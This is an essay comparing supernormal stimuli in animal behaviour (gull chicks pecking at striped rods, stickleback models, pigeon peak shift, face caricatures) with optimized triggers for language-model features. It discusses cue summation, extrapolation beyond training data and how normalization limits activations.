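Newly hatched herring gulls peck at their parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot on the lower half, and the parent regurgitates food for them. In a study published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly modified, and compared how much the chicks pecked at them. Chicks pecked more at a long, narrow bill than at a normal one. The most effective object was a slender red rod, pointed at one end and with three white bands near the point, which drew more pecks than an accurate three-dimensional model of a gull's head.

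Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison on a closely related species, with 31 incubator-hatched chicks that had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds, the rod received an average of 21.7 pecks and a flat cardboard head received 17.1. The effect is real, but the rod's 27 percent advantage is smaller than the experiment's fame might suggest. Ross-Smith made six copies of each object and rolled a die to choose among them, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the result.

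The preference for thin rods also has a limit. When Ross-Smith varied the rod's diameter from 1 to 12 millimeters, 54 chicks pecked most at the rods of 3 and 4.5 millimeters, about 18.6 times in 30 seconds. They pecked the thinnest rod 13.3 times and the thickest 15.7 times.

Adult gulls respond to exaggerated eggs. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, decorated about two hundred fake eggs with different patterns and made others that were glass, square or giant. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he and his students replaced real eggs with fake ones in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The gulls did not retrieve flat eggs placed beside the nest and had little interest in square ones, but they went to great lengths to retrieve a very big egg with rounded corners. In later work, Baerends and Rudolf Drent offered gulls pairs of dummy eggs and recorded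 which egg the birds chose. Their group did research in twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999).

Size is a safer example than color or markings, because accounts of this research differ on those. The university says the gulls cared little about either, whereas Ross-Smith cites Baerends and Drent among the evidence that birds respond supernormally to particular egg colors as well as sizes. Popular accounts often include the claim that birds prefer eggs with exaggerated speckles.

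An exaggerated stimulus can also be a movement. The wings of a female silver-washed fritillary, a large orange butterfly, flash as she flies, which attracts males. Magnus reported in 1958 that flashing at an artificially high rate attracted them even more. Males have also preferred a plain orange paper model to receptive females with normal markings, so a model can attract them without much of the natural pattern.

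Some animals prefer traits that their own species lacks. Male least auklets, which are small seabirds, have no natural crest for an artificial one to exaggerate, but females prefer males that researchers have given one.

### Changing one cue at a time

Ethologists find out which properties of an object matter to an animal by comparing responses to two dummies that differ in a single property. Tinbergen (1948) explains the reasoning in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. An innate reaction usually depends on only a few properties of the situation, which he calls sign stimuli, and the animal ignores the rest even when it can perceive them.

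Tinbergen's main example was the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish that defends a territory in spring. His group put models into more than 20 occupied territories. Males attacked models with red undersides much more intensely than models without red, and the exact shape hardly mattered. A male will attack many red objects that look nothing like a fish. In the wild this rarely causes mistakes, because a red object that enters his territory is almost always another male. A crude cue can therefore produce normal behavior very well, as long as the animal stays in the environment where the cue is reliable.

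Removing a cue can give a misleading result if the other cues are strong enough to produce the response without it. Leiner observed female sticklebacks following males under colored light that hid the red belly, and concluded that the red had no function. Tinbergen objected that the male's zigzag dance and the female's readiness to mate could have been enough without the red. A better test would compare the response with and without the red, and weaken the other cues until losing one of them could make a difference. The token-replacement test for triggers has the same problem. If a prompt contains several phrases that would each activate the feature, replacing one of them might change little even though that phrase matters elsewhere.

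A strong response to a dummy also doesn't prove that the dummy includes every cue that matters. A highly motivated animal may respond to almost anything. One captive robin, for example, mated with a dead companion. Tinbergen recommended comparing each dummy with the live animal it imitates. If the live animal gets a stronger response, the dummy must lack something, but an equally strong response doesn't prove that the dummy is complete.

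Cues are often relations between parts, which makes them hard to list. Nestling thrushes gape toward their parent's head. On a dummy with a body 4 centimeters across, a head of 1 centimeter worked better than one of 3 centimeters. When the body was 8 centimeters across, the nestlings gaped at the larger head. Red on a stickleback's back was far less effective than red on its belly. A list of cues containing only "small head" and "red" would leave out the head's size relative to the body and the position of the red.

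Each reaction also has its own cues. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of any color, and for a long time Tinbergen thought the species was color-blind. But the same butterflies strongly prefer yellow and blue when they look for flowers. Herring gulls will sit on blue, yellow, black or white eggs equally readily, but they peck at red ones and throw them out of the nest. A gull given a red wooden egg of the normal shape repeatedly started to sit down because of the shape, then pecked at the egg instead because of the color. Experiments on incubation alone would not have revealed the pecking. Similarly, a trigger for one feature reveals little about how a model's other features respond to the same text.

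### Whether the cues add up

If an animal responds to several cues, the simplest possibility is that their effects add:

R = R₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Here R₀ is the response to some baseline object and each d is the increase from adding one cue on its own. Ethologists call this rule heterogeneous summation. Seitz formulated it in 1940 for a cichlid fish whose fighting depended on how many cues were present, not which ones. Tinbergen found the same in graylings. Males chased a gliding white dummy less often than a fluttering dark one, and painting the white one dark increased the chases as much as making it flutter did.

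If the rule holds, it largely explains supernormal stimuli. A natural object has each cue only to a limited degree, and an experimenter can combine more cues, or stronger ones, in a single dummy. The stacked phrases in triggers for the "example" neuron seem to work the same way.

Ross-Smith tested the rule on the red rod by separating four of its properties: the white stripes, the red color, the length and the thinness. In one experiment, 22 inexperienced chicks each saw an ordinary cardboard head, the rod, and four altered heads, each with one of the rod's properties. In another experiment, also with 22 chicks, the altered heads each had three of the four properties. The table gives the differences in pecks per 30 seconds, with gains measured relative to the ordinary head and losses relative to the rod.

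| Property | Gain from adding it | Loss from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Three white stripes | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Red bill | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Double length | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Thinness | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sum of the four | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Rod minus ordinary head | 10.5 | 1.9 |

In the experiment that added properties, the gains sum to almost exactly the rod's advantage, but the close match is probably partly luck. The difference between any two averages had a standard error of 1.44 pecks. If the averages are equally precise, the gap between the sum and the rod's advantage has a standard error of about 3.8 pecks, so the result is also consistent with fairly large departures from addition. Of the four properties, only the stripes raised pecking significantly on their own.

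The deletion experiment gives the same ranking, and the losses for stripes and red are close to the gains. But the ordinary head received 20.1 pecks, nearly twice as many as in the other experiment, and the rod's 22.0 was not significantly higher, so the supernormal effect had almost disappeared. Ross-Smith's explanation is that five of the six objects had at least three of the rod's properties, and seeing them made the chicks more eager to peck at everything. Tinbergen had warned that a weak dummy can benefit from the excitement left over from a strong one.

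At least in this experiment, the effects of the properties did not simply add. The long, thin, red bill without stripes received 14.1 pecks, six fewer than the ordinary head, though adding the gains in the table predicts about four more than the head. Greater eagerness can hide differences between objects, but it does not easily explain this reversal.

The addition rule also failed when Hailman separated the head from the bill in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962). Ten chicks pecked at a bill without a head 7.1 times per minute and at a head without a bill 1.1 times, but they pecked at the two together 19.2 times, more than twice the sum. Later studies that Ross-Smith cites found that the effects of color and shape do add in the same species. Heterogeneous summation is therefore a useful first guess about how cues combine, but it has to be tested for each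 new combination.

Hailman also found that exaggeration does not work equally well in every species. The long, thin bill that herring gull chicks had preferred received 20.7 pecks per minute from nine laughing gull chicks, while a normal bill received 26.8. The difference was not significant, but the exaggerated bill showed no advantage. Short bills and bills with rounded tips received only about 10 pecks per minute.

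How much a cue seems to matter depends partly on how one measures it. When Ross-Smith let ten chicks choose between two red strips side by side, the strip with three 3-millimeter-wide stripes received 16.3 pecks and the plain one 1.4. Yet the long, thin, red bill without stripes received 14.1 pecks when chicks saw it alone. A choice test can show which object animals prefer, but it may make the other look almost ineffective. The win rates in Graham and colleagues' comparison of triggers and corpus examples are similarly limited, because they do not show how much the activations differed.

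### Why a chick pecks at a striped rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembles the parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it. To a chick crouching in the nest, the bill above it looks narrow and the red spot looks long and thin. Hailman considered this plausible because a gull's bill is flattened from side to side and would look thinner from below than in profile.

Ross-Smith tested the idea in the experiment with 31 chicks by including a third object, a cardboard head drawn from underneath. If the viewing angle explained the rod's effect, this head should have received more pecks than the head in profile. It received 16.2, compared with 17.1 for the profile and 21.7 for the rod. The chicks did aim better at the head seen from below, missing the red spot with 11 percent of their pecks instead of 19 percent. Begging may be adapted to that angle, but this does not explain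 why the rod attracts so many pecks.

There are other reasons to doubt the explanation. It does not account for the white stripes, which Tinbergen and Perdeck attributed separately to contrast. Chicks of some species whose parents have no red spot also show the supernormal response. And if the response were an adaptation to the first feeding, it should fade afterwards, but Ross-Smith found that pecking at the rod increased over the first two days.

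Another possibility is that the rod looks like food. Lesser black-backed gulls bring young chicks soft prey, including ragworms, which are thin, reddish and segmented. Ross-Smith found that chicks consistently chose striped food over plain food and preferred to eat worms, although discs of chicken received the most pecks. In an earlier study by Conover and Miller, chicks made peeping calls at models resembling a parent's head but were mostly silent at rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. This suggests that they did not take the rods for parents.

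This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Worms have many more than three segments, yet chicks showed no consistent preference for a fully striped strip over one with three stripes. Ross-Smith replies that parents regurgitate prey in a tangled mass, so a chick may see only a few segments clearly. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because it could then fit the results whether or not chicks preferred more stripes. Ross-Smith concludes that the experiments support a link between the rod and feeding but don't establish one.

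The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran suggests instead that the response is an accident of the chick's neural wiring. Natural selection adapts an animal's nervous system to the stimuli its ancestors met, but that system may also respond strongly to things that never affected their survival. Nobody would notice such a preference until an experimenter happened to present the right object. Ross-Smith's experiments were not designed to test this and could not rule it out. The thesis proposes comparing many gull species, on the grounds that an accident of wiring should be common to all of them while an adaptation might vary. I would not expect this to settle the matter, since related species can also share an adaptation.

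The answer may also differ between cues. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) argues that tern chicks respond to movement because of how eyes work in general, while their strong response to blue and weak response to the pattern of a fish's tail could be adaptations to feeding.

Whichever explanation is right, the rod is a poor guide to what chicks look for in a parent. The white stripes contributed most to its effect, but no gull has white stripes on its bill, so they cannot be part of the ordinary response to a parent. The red color can be, but it contributed less. If the feeding hypothesis is correct, pecking serves two purposes and the rod combines cues for both, much as a trigger for a polysemantic feature might. If Ramachandran is correct, chicks respond to the stripes because of a sensitivity that had no purpose. Counting pecks cannot distinguish these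 explanations, because both predict that chicks will peck more at stripes.

Ross-Smith also considers why gulls have not evolved striped bills, even though chicks like stripes so much. Pecking takes energy, and a chick that is too interested in the bill might be slow to turn to the food. The red spot's pigment also comes from the diet and reflects the adult's condition, which matters to its mate, and white stripes might not convey that. So even when a response has a clear function, the stimulus that maximizes it may not be best for the animals.

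### The red spot and the missing correction

In the 1930s Friedrich Goethe showed gull chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with the natural red spot on its bill and one with the spot painted yellow to match the bill. Two chicks taken from a nest pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second. This showed that the spot matters, but a contrasting spot of another color might have worked as well, so Tinbergen compared spots of several colors.

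*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that in Tinbergen's original data, published in Dutch in 1948, chicks pecked more at a model with a black spot than at one with a red spot. Tinbergen later blamed the design of the experiment. He had presented the red-spotted model more often than any other, and chicks lose interest in an object they see repeatedly. He adjusted the data to compensate, which put red first.

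Tinbergen mentioned this correction at first but left it out of his 1951 and 1953 books. Talpa's *The red spot* quotes a 2009 *Nature* news story in which John Whitfield compares the experiment to an anecdote that grew "slightly more legendary" with each retelling. Tinbergen eventually described showing all the models equally often, an experiment he had never carried out. Ten Cate examined these changes in a separate essay and, according to the abstract that Machteld (2013) reproduces, considered whether Tinbergen's expectations had biased his account.

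Ten Cate and colleagues then ran both versions with replicas of the original models. The red-spotted model was the chicks' favorite when they presented all the models equally often, but not when they presented it more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done. The other models kept the same order. They also confirmed that the chicks' interest in the red-spotted model declined disproportionately when they saw it more often. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, but for sixty years the textbook result depended on an adjustment that most readers did not know about.

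A language model feature's response does not weaken with repetition, since the same input produces the same activation every time. Unequal numbers of trials can still distort a comparison, but in the opposite direction, by favoring whichever method gets more attempts. The best of 64 searches will tend to beat the best of one even if the two methods are equally good.

### Supernormal compared with what?

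Ethologists often describe supernormal stimuli as larger, louder or more colorful than those an animal commonly encounters, but such stimuli may still occur in nature. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks respond best to well-defined red spots above a certain size, and the spots of adult gulls vary. One bird that Ross-Smith photographed had an unusually large spot that extended well onto the upper half of its bill. A model with a large spot could therefore draw a stronger response than one with an average spot and still resemble a real adult gull. In that case, "supernormal" would only mean that the animal prefers the upper end of the range it already encounters.

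This objection doesn't apply to the striped rod, because no gull's bill looks like it. However, Ross-Smith compared the rod with a standard cardboard head whose proportions fell within the natural range, not with the real bill that would provoke the most pecking. The rod's 27 percent advantage over a typical head might not hold against the most effective parent in the colony. An activation ratio above 1 is a stricter result in this respect, because the comparison is with the strongest example found.

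Animals regularly encounter some supernormal stimuli in nature. A cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, and the chick's large, colorful gape and intense begging calls may stimulate the host parents more than their own chicks do, although researchers dispute some of the evidence. Hostile input is similar in that it is exaggerated compared with ordinary text, but deployed models still encounter it.

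## Why responses grow beyond the range of experience

No ancestor of a gull chick ever begged from a striped red rod, so natural selection could neither favor nor discourage pecking at one. Similarly, training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts its training text better. If that text contains nothing like the trigger, no adjustment ever depended on how the feature responds to it. The response is accidental in that sense, but it still comes from weights that training did adjust, so it may reveal something about how the feature behaves in natural text.

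### The argument that training never shaped the response

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the argument about a different kind of unusual input. Researchers often explain a text classifier's decision by masking some of the words and measuring how far its confidence drops. But suppose someone trains a classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary and then replaces a word with a special mask token. That token never appeared in the training data, so the classifier can't have learned from the data how to respond to it. Its output depends mostly on its designers' choices and its random initial weights.

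Readers expect such an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but it partly reflects something else, so Hase and colleagues call it "socially misaligned." As a remedy, they trained classifiers on both the ordinary texts and copies with most of the words removed. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while the classifiers became much more robust to missing words. This is some evidence that ordinary training had left the response to such inputs partly undetermined.

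Evolution leaves responses unsettled in the same way. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) simulated populations of "actors", which vary in appearance, and "reactors", which decide how much effort to spend on an actor. An effort of 0.5 is best for the reactor, but the actor always benefits from more. When only one appearance was possible, the effort was stable at 0.5. When several were possible, mutation kept producing actors whose appearance drew more effort than was good for the reactors, and these actors spread. Selection then reduced the response to the new appearance. Selection could not act on responses to appearances that no actor was using, so those responses drifted at random.

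An optimizer searching for triggers is in the same position as the actors, except that the feature never adapts to it. If a feature's responses to unfamiliar prompts were independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of n responses would average n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 after 99 prompts. The strength of a trigger would then reflect only how many prompts the optimizer had tried.

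### Why the response still follows a rule

The simulated reactors had a separate response for every appearance, and neither animals nor language models can work like that. Enquist and colleagues point out that 1,000 receptors, each either on or off, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far more than any brain could list. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ different 12-token prompts, and a model has to compute its responses to all of them from one set of weights. When training changes the response to "for example" in an ordinary sentence, it also changes the response to countless strings that nobody has written. The response to a trigger is a by-product of training, which never rewarded it, but it still follows regular rules.

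In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained small ReLU networks on curved functions and followed their outputs along straight paths away from the training data. Outside the training range, the outputs became linear almost immediately, and a straight line explained more than 99 percent of their variance in every case.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ReLU network trained on the function x² with inputs between −3 and 3. Just below x = 3, the curve has a slope of about 6, and beyond that point the network continues at the same slope, along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 it gives 27, while the correct answer is 36. Anyone who had measured the network's slope near 3 could have predicted this error.

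The law also depends on the type of unit. Rocha and colleagues fitted the same curve with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, and the network's output flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, which are common in language models, the output kept growing in both directions. A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but fitting a symmetrical curve takes some units that grow in each direction, and each group dominates on its own side. All three networks had fitted the training range almost perfectly, so the type of unit hardly mattered there, but it determined what happened outside that range. Hase and colleagues' complaint therefore still applies to some extent.

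Gaps in the training data can also leave the rule undetermined. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can learn a linear function everywhere if its training data extend in every direction. If the data lack some combinations, the network may extrapolate incorrectly. Their example is an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Similarly, two phrases that affect a text feature might always occur together in training. Training would then determine their joint effect but not how much each contributes, and an optimizer could find a prompt that exploits the way the network happened to split the effect between them.

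Results from larger networks seem at first to contradict this growth. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images or texts become less familiar, a network's predictions usually drift toward a constant close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing internal states that match the later layers' weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominate the output.

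This fits the observation that random tokens leave most SAE latents at zero. But Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are optimized to make a network go wrong. Triggers come from the same sort of search. The typical response to strange text is therefore a poor guide to the response to a trigger, because the optimizer keeps only the few strings whose signal doesn't fade.

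### Hanson's pigeons

Hanson's 1959 experiment is the classic demonstration that a response can peak outside an animal's experience. He rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with one color (S+) and gave no reward when the key showed a similar color (S−). In one group, S+ was a light of 550 nanometers (nm) and S− was 560 nm. As Livesey and McLaren (2009) recount in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, these birds strongly preferred a light of 540 nm, which they had never seen in training, to the 550 nm light that had earned them food. Their responses fell off sharply at 530 nm and below. Pigeons that had seen only S+ in training responded most to S+.

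This is peak shift, and the standard explanation is older than the experiment. In 1937 Kenneth Spence proposed that reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar stimuli, while the lack of reward creates a tendency not to respond that is strongest at S− and spreads in the same way. The animal's behavior reflects the difference between the two. Suppose that both tendencies follow a bell curve with a width of 15 nm, that excitation has a height of 1 at 550 nm, and that inhibition has a height of 0.6 at 560 nm. The net response at wavelength x is

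r(x) = exp(−(x − 550)² / 450) − 0.6 exp(−(x − 560)² / 450)

where 450 is twice the square of 15.

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 544 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The net response peaks near 544 nm, where it is about 12 percent higher than at 550 nm. It is higher because inhibition falls by 0.14 between 550 and 544 nm, while excitation falls by only 0.08. Nothing in training strengthened the response to 544 nm in particular.

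The peak therefore reflects a contrast with what the bird learned to reject, not a typical instance of what it learned to accept. If S− had been 540 nm, the peak would have been near 556 nm, with the same rewarded color. Someone who knew the bird's favorite color could not work out which color had earned it food without also knowing the rejected color. The effects of rejected stimuli at equal distances on either side of S+ should cancel, so the peak should stay at S+. *When time matters*, a study of conditioning that used this arrangement, reports no peak shift.

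The two-curve example is a simplification and does not match all of Hanson's results. In his experiment, the peak moved further the closer S− was to S+. In the example, the shift grows from 0.6 to 4 to 6 nm as S− moves from 590 to 570 to 560 nm, but falls to 5 nm when S− is at 555 nm. The example reproduces Hanson's order only if inhibition is stronger when the colors are harder to tell apart. That seems plausible, and raising the height of the inhibition curve to 0.9 for an S− at 555 nm gives a shift of about 10 nm.

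In people, a displaced peak can have a different cause. In *Effects of Discrimination Difficulty on Peak Shift and Generalization*, Lee, Cahyadi and colleagues (2024) asked students to predict which colors between green and blue would lead to an imaginary electric shock. Harder discriminations led to less peak shift, the opposite of Hanson's finding. The average curve mixed two kinds of participant. Some followed a rule such as "the bluer the color, the more likely the shock", so their predictions kept rising to the end of the range. Others judged by similarity, and their predictions fell again beyond a peak near S+. Of the 157 students analyzed, the researchers classed 69 as following a rule, 69 as judging by similarity and 19 as guessing.

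Livesey and McLaren even saw the curve change during a test. Their participants had learned to distinguish two very similar greens, and at first they responded most accurately to colors slightly beyond those two. After seeing the whole range several times without feedback, they responded most accurately to the extremes. The location of a peak thus depends on the rule behind the responses, and different rules can produce the same average peak.

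### More stimulation or a different mixture

Spence's curves cannot explain responses that keep rising, because both curves eventually fall to zero. Ghirlanda and Enquist (1999), in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, start instead from the sense organs. They represent a stimulus s as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor cell, and measure the overlap of two stimuli by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The tendency to respond then increases with

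d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻ = s·(s⁺ − s⁻)

Interpretability researchers do the same calculation when they measure how far a model's internal state lies along some direction. Here the direction runs from the rejected stimulus to the rewarded one.

Now take stimuli on the straight line through the two familiar ones, s(x) = x s⁺ + (1 − x) s⁻, so that x is 0 at S− and 1 at S+. Substituting this into the formula gives

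d(x) = x ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖² + constant

The squared length is always positive, so d keeps rising past S+ for as long as the receptors can follow.

Loudness and brightness behave roughly like this, because a more intense stimulus activates the same receptors more strongly. In an experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, one group of rats learned to respond to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and another group learned the reverse. In both groups, responses rose from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one and continued to rise beyond it. Rats rewarded for the quieter noise therefore responded more to even quieter noises, so responses grow in the direction that leads from the unrewarded stimulus to the rewarded one, even when that means lower intensity.

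Color and pitch work differently because each receptor responds most strongly to a particular wavelength or frequency. A change of color increases the activity of some receptors and reduces that of others, while the total stays about the same. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this a rearrangement of stimulation. The stimuli along such a dimension lie on a curve instead of a line, and d rises to a peak and then falls. If pigeons learn to peck during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during silence, the peak is at 1,000 hertz, since silence overlaps equally with every tone. If S− is another color or tone close to S+, the peak shifts away from S−.

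*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reports that responses often keep rising along intensity dimensions, and that some unfamiliar stimuli produce considerably stronger responses than familiar ones. When stimulation is only rearranged, responses peak close to familiar stimuli, and the peak is not much higher than the familiar response. The paper reports this difference across insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for both learned and inherited responses.

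They also conclude that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle. The ringed plover, a shorebird, shows how the two might be connected. Its eggs have dark brown speckles on light brown, but plovers preferred dummies with black speckles on white. If the natural egg serves as S+ and the brown-gray sand around the nest as S−, the dummy lies beyond the egg on the line from sand to egg, because its speckles are darker than the egg's and its background is lighter. Zebra finches learn as chicks what each sex looks like, and males prefer a beak color that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does.

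The case is good for the overall shape of the curves but weaker for individual supernormal stimuli. We know what S− was in Hanson's experiment because he chose it. Ghirlanda and Enquist are guessing that sand plays this role for the plover, and they call their conclusion provisional because the original researchers tried no other dummies. They do make a testable prediction that plovers should prefer a plain sand-colored egg to one with light speckles on a dark background. It is hard even to guess what S− would be for the gull chick's striped rod.

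Adding a relevant phrase to a text is most like increasing intensity, and replacing a phrase is most like rearrangement. If the analogy holds, triggers that far exceed the dataset maximum should mostly do so by stacking cues, as "ie for example" does. The large margin also would not make them better examples of the property.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) illustrates this with an image optimized for a model that predicts brain activity. The model predicted a response in a face-selective area about four times as strong as its prediction for a portrait photograph. According to the paper, the model is not treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison used only one photograph, so the ratio might be smaller with a larger set of portraits.

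The overlap model does not cover every kind of learning. As it stands, it can't represent an animal that responds to A and to B but not to both together, or a text feature that does the same with two phrases. It also has trouble with blocking. Some animals learn to respond to a light and a tone together, while others learn the light first and the combination later. The second group responds less to the tone alone, even though both groups may respond equally to the combination.

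### Two detectors with the same best input

Features can differ in the same way. Suppose that three phrases are cues for a feature and that c is the number of them in a prompt. Compare two possible detectors:

A = ReLU(3c − 1)

B = ReLU(3c − 7)

| Cues in the prompt | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |

Detector A responds to any of the three phrases, while detector B responds only when all three are present. The prompt with all three maximizes both, so an optimizer would return the same trigger for each. If each phrase occurs independently in 1 percent of natural passages, A is active on about 3 percent of them, mostly because of a single phrase, and B is active on one in a million. "Responds to these phrases" therefore describes A fairly well, but it leaves out that B needs all three.

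The activation ratio doesn't reliably distinguish A from B either. In a corpus where no passage has more than one of the phrases, A has a dataset maximum of 2 and the trigger's ratio is 4. B is zero throughout such a corpus, so it has no ratio, and a researcher might mistake it for a dead feature that the optimizer has activated. But if the corpus includes one passage with all three phrases, both ratios are 1.

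Deleting one cue at a time distinguishes A from B, because A falls from 8 to 5 and B falls from 2 to 0. Deleting a second cue leaves A at 2, so one phrase is enough to activate it. Testing each phrase alone is also useful, because removing one cue can change little when the others are enough, as in Leiner's stickleback experiment.

The argument that training never shaped the response is stronger for B than for A. A ReLU unit passes no correction back to its incoming weights while its output is zero. Training could have adjusted A on every passage that contained one of the phrases, and A's response to all three follows from the resulting weights and threshold. If no training passage contained all three, training could not have corrected B through its own output. B's response to the trigger would then be left over from the random starting weights or from changes elsewhere in the network. A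 strong response outside the training data is therefore better evidence about a feature that also responds, more weakly, within that data.

Hase and colleagues' warning also applies to the deletion test, because a trigger with a phrase missing is usually just as unlike training text as the whole trigger. They accept, however, that for a particular trained model the deletion certainly caused the change in output, since only the deleted words differ. Deletion can therefore show how the detector combines the cues in the trigger, but not how often those combinations occur in natural text.

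### How normalization limits growth

In both detectors, each further cue adds the same amount to the input. Inside a language model the gains usually shrink, because most models normalize their internal state before each layer reads it. A common method divides the state by its length, so that a layer reads

n(z) = √d · z / ‖z‖

where d is the number of entries in the state z. Layer normalization, an older method, first subtracts the average entry. Models then apply learned scaling factors, which don't affect the argument here. Multiplying the whole state by ten changes nothing after this step. In Ghirlanda and Enquist's terms, the layer sees no changes of intensity, only rearrangements.

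Suppose that each cue adds one unit to the state in the feature's direction, and that everything else in the state is perpendicular to that direction and has length q. Apart from the constant √d, the layer then reads the feature as

c / √(c² + q²)

| Cues | Reading if q = 2 | Reading if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

With q = 2, the second cue adds 0.26 and the third only 0.12, and the reading cannot exceed 1 however many cues are added. Halving the competing content raises the reading of a single cue from 0.45 to 0.71, the same increase as adding a second cue. Optimizing only for activation favors neither method over the other. A trigger may therefore be strong partly because it lacks the names, topics and grammar that fill up the state in ordinary prose.

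Gibberish might be good filler for this purpose. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller internal signals in later layers, so strange tokens might add less competing content than sensible ones. This is only a conjecture for language models, because Kang and colleagues measured signal size mainly in image classifiers.

A ceiling on the reading also doesn't prevent large activation ratios. If a neuron subtracts a threshold of 0.4 from the reading, then with q = 2 its output is 0.05 for one cue and 0.43 for three. The output grows about ninefold, although the reading less than doubles. When most natural passages only just exceed the threshold, a modest change in the state can look very large if it is measured by the activation ratio.

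Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, show how much normalization changes a network's behavior far from its training data. They trained small networks on a straight line, a parabola and a sine wave. Outside the training range, networks without normalization continued the trend they had near its edge. With a single layer normalization anywhere in the network, the output soon leveled off. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks after full training, one such layer keeps the average output within a finite limit for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

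Ziomek and colleagues proved a limit on a normalized network's outputs outside the training data. This limit covers the worst case and may lie far above ordinary outputs, so it doesn't predict how strong a trigger will be. It also depends partly on training. They showed that some settings of the network's weights fit the training data perfectly and still allow arbitrarily large outputs. They exclude these settings only by assuming a particular kind of training from random starting weights.

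Normalization complicates the deletion test too. In the example with three cues and q = 2, deleting a phrase that is irrelevant to the feature but makes up half of the other content raises the activation from 0.83 to 0.95. Deleting a cue likewise removes whatever else that phrase contributed to the state, so the drop in activation may understate the cue's effect. Replacing the phrase with several neutral ones and averaging the results reduces this problem.

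For SAE latents, the effect depends on where researchers attach the autoencoder. Many SAEs read the state before normalization, where a latent can also rise because the whole state is longer. In either case, one can measure c and q separately for the trigger and for the feature's top examples in ordinary text. If c is no larger for the trigger but q is smaller, the trigger has no more of what the feature detects than those examples do, and less of everything else.

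## Caricatures and exaggeration that preserves identity

A caricature of a face is also off-distribution, because no real person has exactly those proportions. Yet people who know the person can often recognize them from it, under some conditions faster than from an accurate drawing, which psychologists call the caricature effect. Caricature is the most favorable comparison for triggers, since the exaggeration seems to bring out something already in the face. It also has to preserve the person's identity, whereas a supernormal stimulus only has to keep producing the animal's response.

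### Subtract the average, multiply, add it back

Susan Brennan wrote the first program for drawing caricatures in the early 1980s. It stores a face as a list f of the positions of its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and an average face m as a list of the same landmarks. The caricature is

c = m + k(f − m)

With k = 1 the program returns the original face. Values above 1 give a caricature, and values between 0 and 1 give an anticaricature, which is closer to the average. Researchers usually quote the exaggeration as a percentage, so a 50 percent caricature has k = 1.5. If a man's eyes are 70 millimeters apart and the average is 64, they are 73 millimeters apart in his 50 percent caricature and 67 in his 50 percent anticaricature. The program scales each feature's difference from the average, so a nose of average length stays the same and nobody has to decide in advance what is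 distinctive about the face.

The distance between a caricature and the original is |k − 1| times ‖f − m‖, so a caricature and an anticaricature of the same degree are equally far from the original. This makes the anticaricature a good control, because if people recognize the caricature better than the anticaricature, the amount of distortion can't be the reason.

### Line drawings and photographs

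Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, tested the program on 20 graduate students in Stanford's psychology department. The students tried to name 18 people in the department, most of whom they knew, from 37-line drawings. Every student saw six faces as accurate tracings of a photograph, six as 50 percent caricatures and six as 50 percent anticaricatures.

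| Drawing | Correctly named | Average time to name |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent anticaricature | 27% | 12.3 s |
| Accurate | 38% | 6.4 s |
| 50 percent caricature | 33% | 3.2 s |

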